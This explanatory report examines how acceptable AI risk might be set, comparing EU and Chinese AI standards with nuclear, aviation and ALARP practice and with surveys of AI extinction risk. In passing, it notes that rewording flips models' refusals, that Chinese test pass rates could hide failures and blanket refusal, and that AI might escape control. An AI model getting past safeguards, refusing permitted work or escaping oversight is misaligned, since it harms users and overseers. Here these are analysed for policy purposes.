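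CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) seems premature in claiming that "This standard changes everything". EN 18286 covers quality management, so it helps a company organise its procedures and records. Standards on risk management and cybersecurity are to follow. A company can therefore follow the only finished standard in full without having an agreed way to measure robustness or decide which risks are acceptable.

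The EU postponed the rules, citing the missing standards and the late appointment of national authorities. Most requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, credit and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are fixed, so the rules will apply even if the standards are late again.

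Systems already on sale before the deadline are also exempt until the company significantly changes their design. A company that puts a hiring tool on the market in November 2027, for example, can keep selling it without meeting the requirements. Developers revise AI products often, so the exemption may not last long, but it rewards companies for launching before the deadline. The exemption is narrower for systems meant for public authorities.

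### Pass rates in China

GB/T 45654-2025 applies to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public, especially those that could shape public opinion. State laboratories, universities and companies such as Baidu, Alibaba and DeepSeek helped draft it. The main text requires at least 90% of sampled outputs to be free of 31 listed risks. The other figures for a service's answers are in an appendix of reference methods.

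| What testers check | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to questions about the listed risks | 1,000 by hand and 1,000 by software | 90% free of those risks |
| Questions the service should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the service should answer | 300 | At most 5% refused |

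The last test is sensible because a chatbot that refused every question would otherwise get a perfect score. The test's questions must cover subjects such as China's political system, history and culture, as well as gender, age and health.

The Chinese authorities' list of safety risks begins with incitement to subvert state power and harm to the national image, followed by terrorism, pornography and false information. It also includes nine kinds of discrimination, leaks of trade secrets, invasions of privacy, and seriously inaccurate answers in fields such as medicine. The list is broader than most Western company frameworks, but it also counts some political criticism as a safety failure.

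All 31 risks count equally towards the 90%. Suppose a provider writes the smallest permitted set of 2,000 questions, with the minimum 50 about promoting terrorism. A service that failed only those 50 would score 97.5% on average. It could fail every question about two more risks and still pass. The refusal test has the same weakness. Terrorism might account for only 20 of its 500 questions, so a service that answered all of those and refused the rest would score 96%. The main text requires services to refuse obviously extreme questions, but a service could break this rule and still pass both tests. Providers must also monitor for malicious inputs, but the standard sets no pass rate for withstanding them, so its pass rates are a poor measure of robustness against attackers.

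Providers can use the tests to assess themselves, and outside testers and government departments can use them as a reference. A catalogue entry, *GB/T 45654-2025* (2025), lists the standard as recommended rather than mandatory. In practice it has more force than that label suggests, because its stated purposes include supporting the system under which providers file their services with the authorities. The translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubt that officials can enforce the stricter measures, given how fiercely Chinese AI companies compete.

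### Fixing the limit before the test

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) object that the EU, NIST and other authorities require AI risk to be acceptable without stating how much risk is acceptable or how to verify it. As a result, they argue, companies produce evidence of procedures, such as logs and appointed officers, which contains no claim about the system that a test could disprove.

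Levy and Perl propose that a public authority first set the highest failure rate it would accept and the range of conditions in which that rate must hold. Engineers would then sample the system's behaviour and calculate an upper bound on its failure rate, and the system would pass only if the bound was no higher than the accepted rate. Levy and Perl compare the authority's choice with setting a speed limit, which also means accepting some deaths in exchange for mobility. They want the authority to publish the rate and its reasons so that people affected by the system can contest them.

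The example is a car that brakes automatically when its camera detects a pedestrian. The authority multiplies the chance of failure in each condition by how often the condition occurs, then adds the results. Suppose it allows 10 missed pedestrians per million encounters. Ordinary sensor noise is always present and causes five misses per million. Glare affects a tenth of encounters and causes 20 misses per million of those, which adds two. A scratched lens affects one encounter in a hundred and causes 200 misses per million of those, which adds another two. The total is nine, so the car passes. If scratched lenses were twice as common, the total would be 11 and the car would fail.

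Levy and Perl support their case with research by Stanovsky and colleagues, who found that small changes of wording made leading language models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time. This also makes the Chinese figures less reliable. A service that refuses 95% of the questions in one set might refuse far fewer after minor rewording, and the appendix does not require testers to reword the questions.

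Even so, the Chinese standard GB/T 45654-2025 partly contradicts the objection, because in it a public authority fixed a numerical limit in advance, along with minimum sample sizes and a rule for passing or failing. Levy and Perl discuss three sets of Chinese regulations on algorithms and AI-generated content, but not this standard. Their claim still holds in a narrower form, because the standard limits the share of bad answers in a test rather than risk. That share does not reflect how often users ask such questions or how much harm the answers do. The provider may also write the test questions.

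Levy and Perl acknowledge several of their proposal's problems. Their certificate would not cover fairness, deliberate attacks or conditions outside the chosen range, so the housing chatbot could earn one while marking down applicants for their dialect. Their statistical method assumes a pattern in the model's scores that is often absent when testers add typing errors to a language model's input, so it suits a braking camera better than a chatbot.

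The braking example is also a plan, with no measurements from a real car. Levy and Perl borrow aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, but their tools measure failures per input, so converting between them requires assuming how many inputs an hour of driving contains. By the formula they cite, confirming a rate of one in a billion with 99% confidence would take more than two billion billion samples.

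### The case for leaving the number out

A single numerical limit in the AI Act would have to suit lifts, credit scores and asylum decisions. A 2% error rate might be welcome in software that finds tumours doctors miss but intolerable in software that selects people for arrest. Technology also changes faster than legislation, and a company that met a fixed limit would have no legal reason to do better, even when improvement had become cheap.

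The drafting of the Act gives some support to this view. The Commission's original proposal would have required providers to reduce risks as far as possible and to judge any remaining risks acceptable. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, written during the negotiations, calls this approach unworkable and argues for considering reasonableness, costs and benefits, with guidance from regulators and more involvement of the people concerned. The final text requires providers to reduce risks only as far as technically feasible. One figure for every system could not easily replace the weighing of costs and benefits that the article proposes.

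Legal limits are also difficult to set for frontier models because researchers do not agree on how to measure the risk. Ziosi and colleagues say that the pace of change has prevented a stable scientific consensus on how to manage it. A legal limit could therefore seem more precise than any test could justify. Numerical limits are also awkward for protecting rights. If a regulator allowed a hiring system to reject a certain share of applicants because of their race, it would be licensing discrimination. Levy and Perl respond to such objections that every deployed system already has some failure rate, and that stating it is more honest than leaving it hidden. This is persuasive for accidents, but less so for discrimination, which their method does not measure.

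These are good reasons to keep a universal numerical threshold out of legislation. They are much weaker reasons to oppose limits for particular uses, which standards committees could set and revise as the technology improved. They also do not justify letting the company that profits from the system choose the limits. If the missing European standards do not set such limits by December 2027, a company selling hiring software in the EU will be able to choose its own threshold, run the tests and sign the declaration of conformity itself.

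## How much risk is acceptable, and is that for experts or the public to say?

A standards committee setting a risk limit for hiring software or chatbots would need a way to choose the number. Engineers, economists and psychologists have worked on this problem since the late 1960s. Nuclear power prompted much of the work, because many people opposed it even though engineers estimated its risks were low. Researchers have tried inferring a limit from the risks people already run, asking people what risk they would accept, and comparing the cost of extra safety with the harm it prevents.

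### Inferring a limit from past behaviour

In 1969 Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and dean at the University of California, Los Angeles, published an article in *Science* that used accident statistics to work out how much risk is acceptable. He estimated the benefit of each activity in dollars per person and its risk in deaths per hour of exposure, and plotted one against the other. Researchers call his method revealed preferences, because it treats what a society has done as evidence of what it is willing to accept. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, set out its two assumptions: that national accident records show consistent patterns, and that the preferences behind them last long enough to be useful for prediction.

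He drew three tentative conclusions. The public seemed willing to accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. People seemed to judge other risks against the ordinary risk of dying from disease. Acceptable risk seemed to rise with the third power of the benefit, so an activity twice as beneficial could be eight times as dangerous and still be acceptable.

Otway and Cohen repeated the calculations with Starr's data and got different results. For voluntary activities, the best fit had risk rising as the 1.8 power of benefit, which would let an activity with twice the benefit be about 3.5 times as dangerous. For involuntary ones it was about the sixth power, which would allow 64 times the danger. The involuntary curve was fitted to only three points, for motor vehicles, commercial aviation and electric power. Starr had also plotted natural hazards, but that point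 had no benefit attached and its place on the chart was arbitrary. The two fitted curves crossed, so there was no constant ratio of 1,000 between them.

Single assumptions also had a large effect on the results. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 a year for each American, while Otway and Cohen got about $100 using another reasonable method. They agreed that choice and control affect which risks people will take, but doubted that anyone could use these data to measure the effect. They also noted that Starr had included proper caveats, which people who cited him often left out.

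People may live with a risk without accepting it. Starr found that accident rates in mining rose steeply with miners' wages, which could mean that miners accepted more danger in return for higher pay. But Otway and Cohen found that larger coal mines generally paid more and had fewer accidents. Miners in the small, dangerous mines may have had no better job available.

Starr later suggested, in *Risk Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* (1981), that the risk from a plant should never exceed that of "routine living", which he put at about 1 death a year for every 10,000 people. He said designers should aim for 1 in 100 million, because they could only estimate a plant's risk by calculation and the gap would leave room for error. The abstract is consistent about the upper limit, but it also gives the lower figure as 0.1 deaths per million, which is ten times higher, and Khlaaf and Myers West repeat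 both versions. Starr also wanted people living near a plant to receive local benefits as compensation, which the operator would count as a running cost.

### Asking people directly

In 1978, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, about 30 activities and technologies, including motorcycles, handguns and nuclear power. The participants judged how risky and how beneficial each one was, and what level of risk would be acceptable.

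Participants generally thought current risks were too high, and the risks they perceived bore little relation to the benefits. This counts against Starr's assumption that society has already reached an acceptable balance. However, the greater the benefit, the more risk participants would accept. They agreed with Starr that benefits can justify risks but did not think existing risks followed that principle.

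Seventy-six members of a civic group cannot represent a country, and their answers also depended on how the researchers asked. Participants who considered the benefits first consistently accepted more risk than those who considered the risks first. Participants also didn't have to pay for the safety they asked for, and a person may reasonably want safer cars but refuse to buy one at twice the price.

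The more lasting result concerned what people mean by risk. Participants also rated the 30 items on nine characteristics, such as whether people took the risk voluntarily, and the ratings fell into two broad groups, which Slovic later called dread and unknown risk. People most dread hazards that seem uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic and unfair in whom they harm. Unknown risks are new, hard to observe, slow to show their effects and poorly understood by science. Slovic found that the more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted governments to regulate it. Nuclear power scored high on both dread and unknown risk, and an AI system that might escape its developers' control presumably would too.

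*Rating the Risks*, a 1979 article by Slovic, Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein, compared how experts and the public rated the risk of various activities. The experts' ratings followed the number of deaths each activity caused in a year so closely that they seemed to treat risk and yearly deaths as the same thing. Lay people's ratings followed yearly deaths only moderately. When asked how many people would die in an especially bad year, almost 40% of respondents expected nuclear power to kill more than 10,000. Someone who judges risk by an especially bad year will rate a nuclear plant as dangerous even if it has never killed anybody.

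### Putting a price on safety

Economists prefer to compare what a safety measure costs with what it achieves. In cost-benefit analysis, an official puts a money value on every effect of a measure, including the deaths it prevents, and approves the measure if the benefits exceed the costs.

Suppose that 10,000 people live near a chemical works and each has a 1-in-100,000 chance a year of being killed by it. On average, the works will kill one of them every ten years. New valves would halve the risk, preventing one death every twenty years, and would cost £300,000 a year, or £6 million for each death prevented. If the government values preventing a death at £2 million, the valves cost three times what they are worth and fail the cost-benefit test.

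The £2 million figure need not be arbitrary. It could come from finding that people will accept an extra 1-in-10,000 risk of death for about £200, since 10,000 times £200 is £2 million. But this method only works for small risks, because hardly anyone who would take £200 for that risk would take £2 million to be killed for certain. It is of little use for valuing the survival of a whole society. Cost-benefit analysis also adds up gains and losses regardless of who receives them, so the neighbours may bear the risk while the company's customers get the savings.

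British law gives more weight to the neighbours. In *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner's death, the Court of Appeal held that an employer must remove a risk unless the money, time or trouble of doing so is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Parliament put the words "so far as is reasonably practicable" into the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, and engineers usually express the duty as keeping risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The valves in the example cost three times their benefit, which is disproportionate but perhaps not grossly so, and the works might have to fit them. There is no agreed multiple at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate, so the works would have to fit the valves if the regulator drew the line at ten times the benefit, but not if it drew the line at twice.

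HSE combines the rule with an upper and a lower limit. The upper limit is the 1 in 10,000 a year mentioned earlier for the public, and 1 in 1,000 for workers. HSE normally treats anything higher as intolerable whatever the benefits. It regards a risk below about 1 in a million as broadly acceptable and does not usually ask for more. Between the two limits, a company may run the risk if it has kept it as low as reasonably practicable. The legal duty also applies below the lower limit, so a company that finds a cheap improvement there should make it.

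Other authorities differ here too, as they do over large disasters. A table in Water Power Magazine's *Tolerable loss of life criteria from various organisations* lists the British figure for large industrial plants alongside a Dutch limit of 1 in 100,000 for existing facilities and 1 in a million for new ones. The Canadian Dam Association's figure for dam failure is 1 in 1,000. These figures do not all measure quite the same thing.

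The ALARP rule addresses the earlier objection that fixed limits give companies no reason to improve. The European Commission thought the rule too lenient and argued that European law gave employers an absolute duty to protect their workers, but the European Court of Justice dismissed its case in 2007. A more practical weakness is that the company usually makes the first calculation and knows its own costs better than the inspector does.

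For advanced AI, the main obstacle is the calculation. Nobody can say with much confidence how much a safeguard reduces the chance that a model helps someone build a weapon, so nobody can compare that reduction with the cost. Part of the rule would still work without these figures. If one developer tests its models for an obvious danger at modest cost, a rival would struggle to argue that the same test was not reasonably practicable.

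### Who should make the decision?

Like Davis in Physics Today, Starr did not think experts should have the last word. Khlaaf and Myers West report his view that in a democracy the technologist's role ends with measuring the risk. He saw technical experts in decision-making positions as a sign of an autocratic society. His practical reason was that an official limit may not survive without public support, and he gave two American examples. Congress repealed a rule that stopped cars from starting until occupants fastened their seat belts, and it acted to prevent a ban on the sweetener saccharin.

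Starr's method does not fit this view well. An analyst using revealed preferences can work out what the public accepts without asking anyone, and the analyst's choices, such as what value to assign to electricity, largely determine the answer. Starr could reply that his figures were proposals for elected politicians and regulators to adopt or reject.

The best reason for giving experts more power is that acting on public fears can lead to more deaths. In a survey by Lichtenstein and colleagues, people estimated that the most common cause of death listed killed about 10,000 times as many Americans as the rarest, when the real ratio was about a million. They overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. If politicians follow these impressions, they will spend heavily on rare, frightening accidents and neglect ordinary ones. A fixed safety budget saves the most lives when the last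 pound spent on each danger prevents the same number of deaths, and an expert agency is more likely to spend it that way. The economists Richard Zeckhauser and Kip Viscusi called society's system for managing risks deeply flawed, arguing that officials overreact to unlikely but vivid dangers such as nuclear accidents and do too little about voluntary risks. Linnerooth-Buyer discusses this criticism in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*

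This is a strong argument against letting the public estimate the number of deaths, but a weaker one for letting experts decide which deaths matter most. Someone who knows the statistics perfectly may still fear the gas terminal in the earlier example more than the trucks, or object more to a risk that others have imposed. Experts have no special authority to say which of these risks is worse. One can doubt whether a dreaded death deserves more public money than an ordinary one, since a life is lost either way, but that is a moral argument and the public can take part in it.

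Starr's approach, in which experts measure the risk and the public decides whether to accept it, requires experts who can measure the risk and roughly agree on the result. Specialists on nuclear power mostly reassured a worried public, but AI specialists disagree. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, yet 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. On a scale where 5 meant strong agreement that the risks were overstated, AI safety researchers averaged 1.57, while academics and engineers both averaged above 3. A government that left the decision to experts would therefore first have to choose which experts to rely on.

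### What Americans think about AI

Pollsters repeatedly asked Americans about AI in the autumn of 2026. Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, had resigned in September and warned that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", in a post viewed more than 150 million times within 36 hours, according to an opinion article on Common Dreams.

In a survey by the Associated Press and NORC, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought the pace too fast. About eight in ten respondents thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival and 86%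 supported independent safety standards for AI companies. More than seven in ten voters also told Quinnipiac that they preferred candidates who back stricter guardrails (Eastland, *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*).

The public's answers depend on the choices pollsters offer. When Reuters and Ipsos asked whether it was more important for the United States to develop AI safely or to stay ahead of other countries, 73% chose safety, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. In the same week, most respondents to a CBS News and YouGov poll said the United States had to develop AI faster than China, and very few wanted to stop its development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes the majority as wanting to slow AI down, with companies and government sharing responsibility. The two results are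 compatible because people can want both safety and a lead when they don't have to choose between them.

A Public First poll for Politico came closest to showing how much danger people will accept. The Blaze reported in *Poll* (2026) that 17% of respondents thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk of this and 26% a moderate one. These groups add up to 63%, but only 48% wanted to pause development, so at least 15% saw a moderate risk or worse and still did not favour a pause. Some of them may have accepted the danger for the benefits. Others may have doubted that a pause would work, and 22% of the whole sample did not know what to do.

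People can answer all these questions without naming an acceptable level of risk. Academic researchers have come a little closer to asking for one. In *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), researchers described a plausible future in which generative AI helps to settle legal disputes, and asked members of the public how acceptable the risks were and why. Respondents rated the harm as medium in severity (3.02 out of 5) but likely to affect many people. The answers show what people weigh when they accept a risk, but a rating on a scale does not give a regulator a limit. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the organisers of a Harvard book talk asked the audience before and after the event how large the risk was and what priority it deserved, which also leaves open how much risk would be tolerable.

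Campaigners have mostly studied which messages move people. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 respondents and found that warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people in every demographic group, and warnings about extinction the least. The tests predate the AI hacking incidents of 2026, and later polls suggest that fear of extinction has since become more common.

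Companies could ask the public themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer zero for the way it decided how much risk to tolerate, after finding no evidence that the company had consulted the public or sought guidance from regulators on the question.

### A 10% chance in ten years

After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade was greater than 10%. Samuel Marks, who works on safety there, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more concerned.

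Starr's limit applies to a single year, so the comparison needs a yearly figure. If the yearly chance *p* stays constant, the chance of getting through ten years is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. Setting this equal to 90% gives *p* as about 1.05%, or roughly 1 in 100. Everyone would die in the event Hubinger describes, so this is also each person's yearly risk of dying from it.

| Benchmark | Yearly risk of death for one person | How many times greater 1 in 100 is |
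|---|---|---|
| Death from any cause, world average | About 1 in 130 | 1.3 |
| HSE's upper limit for workers | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| Starr's upper limit, and HSE's for the public | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| HSE's lower limit | 1 in a million | 10,000 |
| Starr's design target | 1 in 100 million | 1 million |

Hubinger's estimate implies that AI is about as likely to kill a person in a given year as all other causes combined. This comparison leaves out the difference between many separate deaths and the end of humanity. The physicist Richard Wilson observed that small accidents kill about 2 million people a year worldwide, or 4 billion over 2,000 years, and society carries on. He argued that a single accident killing 4 billion people would be unacceptable even if it happened only once in 2,000 years. Hubinger's estimate puts the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe at twenty times that rate.

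The hundredfold gap is much less certain than it looks. Starr's figure for routine living comes from years of official death counts, whereas Hubinger's is a personal judgment about something that has never happened, and other informed people reach very different estimates. PauseAI's *polls and surveys*, a list kept by a group that campaigns for a pause, includes a survey of AI safety researchers whose answers ranged from about 1% to about 99%. In a larger survey of AI researchers in 2022, the average probability of a "really bad" outcome such as extinction was 14%, but the median was 5%, because a minority with high estimates raised the average. In 2023 the average was between 14% and 19.4%, depending on how the question was worded. These surveys did not ask about a single decade, so their figures can't be converted into yearly risks in the same way.

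There are other reasons for caution. People who are already worried about AI are more likely to take jobs in AI safety. The danger may also be uneven over the decade, as Coxon expects it to rise sharply once AI systems can do AI research themselves, perhaps in 2027 or 2028. Starr thought that greater benefits could justify greater risks, so someone who expects AI to cure major diseases might set a higher limit. But Starr also found that people accept far less risk when others impose it, which weakens that argument for people who never agreed to the risk.

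None of this brings the estimate comfortably below the limit. Starr's estimates for nuclear plants also came from calculation, and he responded to the uncertainty by asking designers to aim 10,000 times below the upper limit. To meet even that upper limit, the chance of extinction over ten years would have to be below about 0.1%. Even if Hubinger's estimate were fifty times too high, AI would still fail the test. Anyone who thinks AI development is acceptably safe by Starr's standard therefore needs good grounds for believing that the risk is below 0.1%, not just for calling Hubinger's number a guess.

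### The Statement on Superintelligence

One way to avoid relying on a disputed number is to require agreement. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a Statement on Superintelligence, whose signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Superintelligence means AI that greatly outperforms humans at essentially all mental tasks. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing it until there is "broad scientific consensus" that this can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in".

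The test gives both experts and the public a veto. The public could refuse a system even if scientists agreed it was safe, as many people refused nuclear power despite engineers' reassurances. The test also puts the burden of proof on developers, which matters when nobody can measure the risk well.

The statement does not define either condition. "Broad" might mean 70% of scientists or 95%, and the result would depend heavily on whether AI safety researchers or engineers made up most of the panel. Scientists could also agree that a system was safe while disagreeing about whether a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster counts as safe. Each person who votes would therefore decide how much risk is acceptable.

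Another objection is that researchers might have to build what the ban forbids to get the evidence needed to lift it. Supporters can answer that researchers could learn a good deal from weaker systems and better theory, and that if they could not, this would be a reason to keep the ban. But weaker systems may not behave like stronger ones, so the consensus might never come. Someone who expects superintelligence to save millions of lives would count the delay as a harm.

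It is also unclear whose support would count. Nearly all the polls described here questioned only Americans, who are about 4% of the world's population, although everyone would bear the risk of extinction. A ban in one country would leave developers elsewhere free to continue, which is the main reason President Trump has given for opposing a slowdown. A bill proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in September 2026 would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set safety rules. Officials would then decide how much risk from the permitted systems was acceptable.

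## How did nuclear power, aircraft and medicines come to be judged safe enough?

For decades, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have made most of the US government's decisions about how much risk to accept from reactors, airliners and drugs. Congress gave each agency a broad duty to protect the public, and the agencies worked out what that duty meant over time, often after an accident had exposed a gap in the rules.

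### Nuclear power and the neighbours' other risks

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 called for "adequate protection" of the public and left the regulator to define it. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published in August 2025, early regulators imagined severe accidents, made pessimistic assumptions about them, and required designers to keep the consequences within limits. They also wanted several layers of protection between the fuel and the public, an approach engineers call defence in depth. They did not use probabilities or calculate how much risk remained.

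In 1975 the government's Reactor Safety Study made the first thorough numerical estimate of the risk from American reactors. In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the cooling water, and about half the core melted. Very little radiation escaped, but the presidential commission that investigated told the NRC to explain more clearly what level of safety it was aiming for.

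The NRC's standing committee of safety advisers proposed trial figures for reactor safety in 1980. It compared reactors with coal, estimating that pollution from a coal plant kills 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours generated. For the same amount of electricity, the committee suggested an upper limit of 10 delayed cancer deaths from a nuclear plant and a goal of fewer than two. It also gave slightly more weight to many early deaths in one accident than to the same number spread over several smaller accidents.

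After a two-year trial of an earlier version, the Commission adopted its final safety goals in 1986. People living near a plant should bear "no significant additional risk", and the risk to society should be comparable to or lower than that of other practical ways of generating electricity. The Commission also set two numerical targets. For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death in a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

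The Commission chose 0.1% because people living or working near a plant would then have no special cause for concern. Many in the industry had argued for 1%, and the Commission said that a risk above 0.1% would not necessarily be significant. The figure was therefore a judgment about how much risk neighbours could reasonably be asked to ignore, and a government that expected them to put up with more could have defended a higher one.

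### From 0.1% to a limit on reactor damage

Inspectors cannot measure whether a plant has raised its neighbours' risk of death by 0.1%, so the NRC's staff use limits on events inside the plant instead. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) explains the calculations.

| Step | Prompt death | Death from cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk from other causes | 5 in 10,000 | 2 in 1,000 |
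| 0.1% of that risk | 5 in 10 million | 2 in 1 million |
| Chance that a neighbour dies if the assumed worst release happens | 3 in 100 | 4 in 1,000 |
| Highest yearly frequency that meets the goal (second row divided by third) | 1 in 60,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Limit after rounding down | 1 in 100,000 for a large early release | 1 in 10,000 for core damage |

A large early release happens before people nearby can get away. The third row comes from a detailed study of the Surry plant in Virginia, and the staff assumed that a single very bad type of accident accounted for all the risk. In the cancer column, they also assumed that the containment building would fail every time the core was damaged. These assumptions make the limits stricter than the goals require. The study estimated that a neighbour of the Surry plant has a yearly risk of prompt death of about 1.6 in 100 million, about one-thirtieth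 of the goal.

The core-damage limit is older than the calculation that links it to the 0.1% goal in the table. The advisers proposed 1 in 10,000 in 1980, and the Commission used it in its 1983 trial policy, before the Surry results existed. The calculation later showed that the limit engineers already favoured was strict enough to meet the goal.

The starting point also changes over time. Accidental deaths in the United States rose from 5 to 6.8 per 10,000 people between 2016 and 2022, largely because of drug overdoses. If the NRC updated the first row with these figures, it could let reactors become a third more dangerous. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance suggests that overdoses may not belong in the total, since the policy refers to accidents to which people are generally exposed.

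The 1986 policy also suggested that a "large release" of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but it did not define "large". NRC staff spent several years trying to write a definition. In 1993 they concluded that any definition would make this guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals, and the Commission let them stop.

### How engineers estimate the chance of a meltdown

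No reactor runs long enough to show whether its core will be damaged once in 10,000 years, so engineers calculate the frequency. They begin with an event that could start an accident, such as a loss of outside electricity, and draw an event tree that branches according to whether each safety system works or fails. For each system they also draw a fault tree, which works backwards from the system's failure to the faults that could cause it. If several faults must happen together, the engineers multiply their probabilities. If any one fault would be enough, they add the probabilities, which is nearly exact when they are small.

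Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 20 years and has two diesel generators, each of which fails to start one time in 50. If the failures are independent, both generators fail one time in 2,500. Suppose also a one-in-ten chance that nobody restores power before the core overheats. The yearly frequency of core damage from this sequence is 0.05 × 0.0004 × 0.1, or 2 in a million. The analyst does the same calculation for all the other accident sequences and adds up the results.

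Now suppose that one in ten of each generator's failures has a cause that disables both, such as contaminated fuel. Both then fail about one time in 430. This one assumption raises the frequency of core damage sixfold, to about 12 in a million, and engineers may have few records to check it against. At Fukushima in Japan in 2011, a tsunami flooded nearly all the backup generators at once. The NRC afterwards ordered American plants to keep extra portable equipment for long power cuts.

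The NRC uses a blackout at Surry as a worked example of a full risk calculation. *NUREG-1150*, the NRC's later study of five plants, found that experience had revealed kinds of failure that the 1975 study had not properly accounted for, including leaking pump seals and faults with a shared cause. Experience had also revealed new ways to rescue a plant in trouble, so some of the earlier errors had made reactors look less safe than they were.

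Critics think the risk figures are too unreliable to regulate by. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that has long criticised nuclear regulation, compared Sequoyah and Watts Bar, two Tennessee plants with the same design and owner. The original calculations put an accident at Watts Bar at about 13 times as likely as one at Sequoyah, and later calculations put it at twice as likely. The group also reported that a backup shutdown system in General Electric reactors had been much less reliable in practice than estimated.

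Defenders can answer that plants of the same design may differ in their wiring, procedures and surroundings, and that analysts should correct their estimates. But a correction that large suggests that the analysts' choices affected the result more than the differences between the plants did.

Operating experience cannot settle the dispute. American power reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years with one serious core melt, which is consistent with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 reactor-years but also with a rate several times higher. The worldwide record looks worse, with at least five reactors suffering severe core damage in about 14,500 reactor-years through the Fukushima accident, or about one for every 3,000 reactor-years. But three of the five were damaged in the same accident at Fukushima, and Chernobyl had a Soviet design that American regulators would not have licensed.

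### Why the numbers never became law

The Commission shared some of the critics' doubts. In 1990 it called the core-damage figure "a very useful subsidiary benchmark", but said the estimates were too uncertain to serve as licensing standards. Plants get licences by complying with detailed regulations, and the NRC uses the safety goals to judge whether those regulations are strict enough. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, write that American operators have to demonstrate that they meet the core-damage limit, which makes it sound more binding than the Commission intended. They report that France uses a stricter threshold of 1 in 100,000, while British regulators rely mainly on safety cases and on the duty to reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable.

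The question came up again when the NRC wrote new rules for advanced reactors, whose designs the older regulations did not fit. The staff's draft would have made the cumulative risk figures from the 1986 goals into legal limits. Commissioner Annie Caputo deleted them. In *Summary of Commissioner Caputo's Substantive Edits to SECY-23-0021*, she argued that the Commission had always meant the goals to apply to reactors in general, not to individual plants. She also argued that the agency has to consider costs when it demands more than adequate protection, and that a fixed risk limit would prevent it from doing so.

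The rule that took effect in 2026 sets no numerical risk target. According to the text on eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, a plant's risk measures and targets must be "acceptable to" the NRC and provide an appropriate level of safety. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), a law firm's commentary, says that applicants propose the measures themselves. This suits unusual designs, because the old limits assume a large water-cooled reactor, and a very small one contains far less radioactive material. It also means the company is the first to suggest how much risk is tolerable.

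In July 2026 the NRC also proposed removing the requirement to keep radiation "as low as reasonably achievable", the American counterpart of the British rule, according to Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026). The dose limits would stay the same.

### One catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours

American aviation rules say that any failure that would prevent an airliner from flying on and landing safely must be "extremely improbable". Regulators interpret this as an average probability of no more than one in a billion per hour of flight.

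1. Historical records showed roughly one serious accident in every million flight hours.
2. About 10% of these accidents came from failures in the aircraft's systems, which makes one in 10 million hours.
3. New aircraft should do no worse, so the target for all system failures together is also one in 10 million hours.
4. An aircraft has about 100 possible failure conditions that could be catastrophic. Sharing the target equally among them gives each one in a billion hours.

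According to Sofema Aviation Services (2024), a training company, regulators "arbitrarily" assumed 100 conditions so that engineers could check each one separately. Otherwise, nobody could have known whether an aircraft met the overall target until engineers had analysed all its systems together. An aircraft with 500 such conditions, all exactly at the limit, would miss the overall target by a factor of five.

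The International Federation of Airworthiness starts from a higher accident rate than Sofema does, four system-related accidents in every 10 million hours. It therefore presents one in 10 million as an improvement, while Sofema presents it as keeping to the past rate. Both arrive at one in a billion, which suggests that regulators wanted a round, demanding figure and that the exact accident rate did not matter much.

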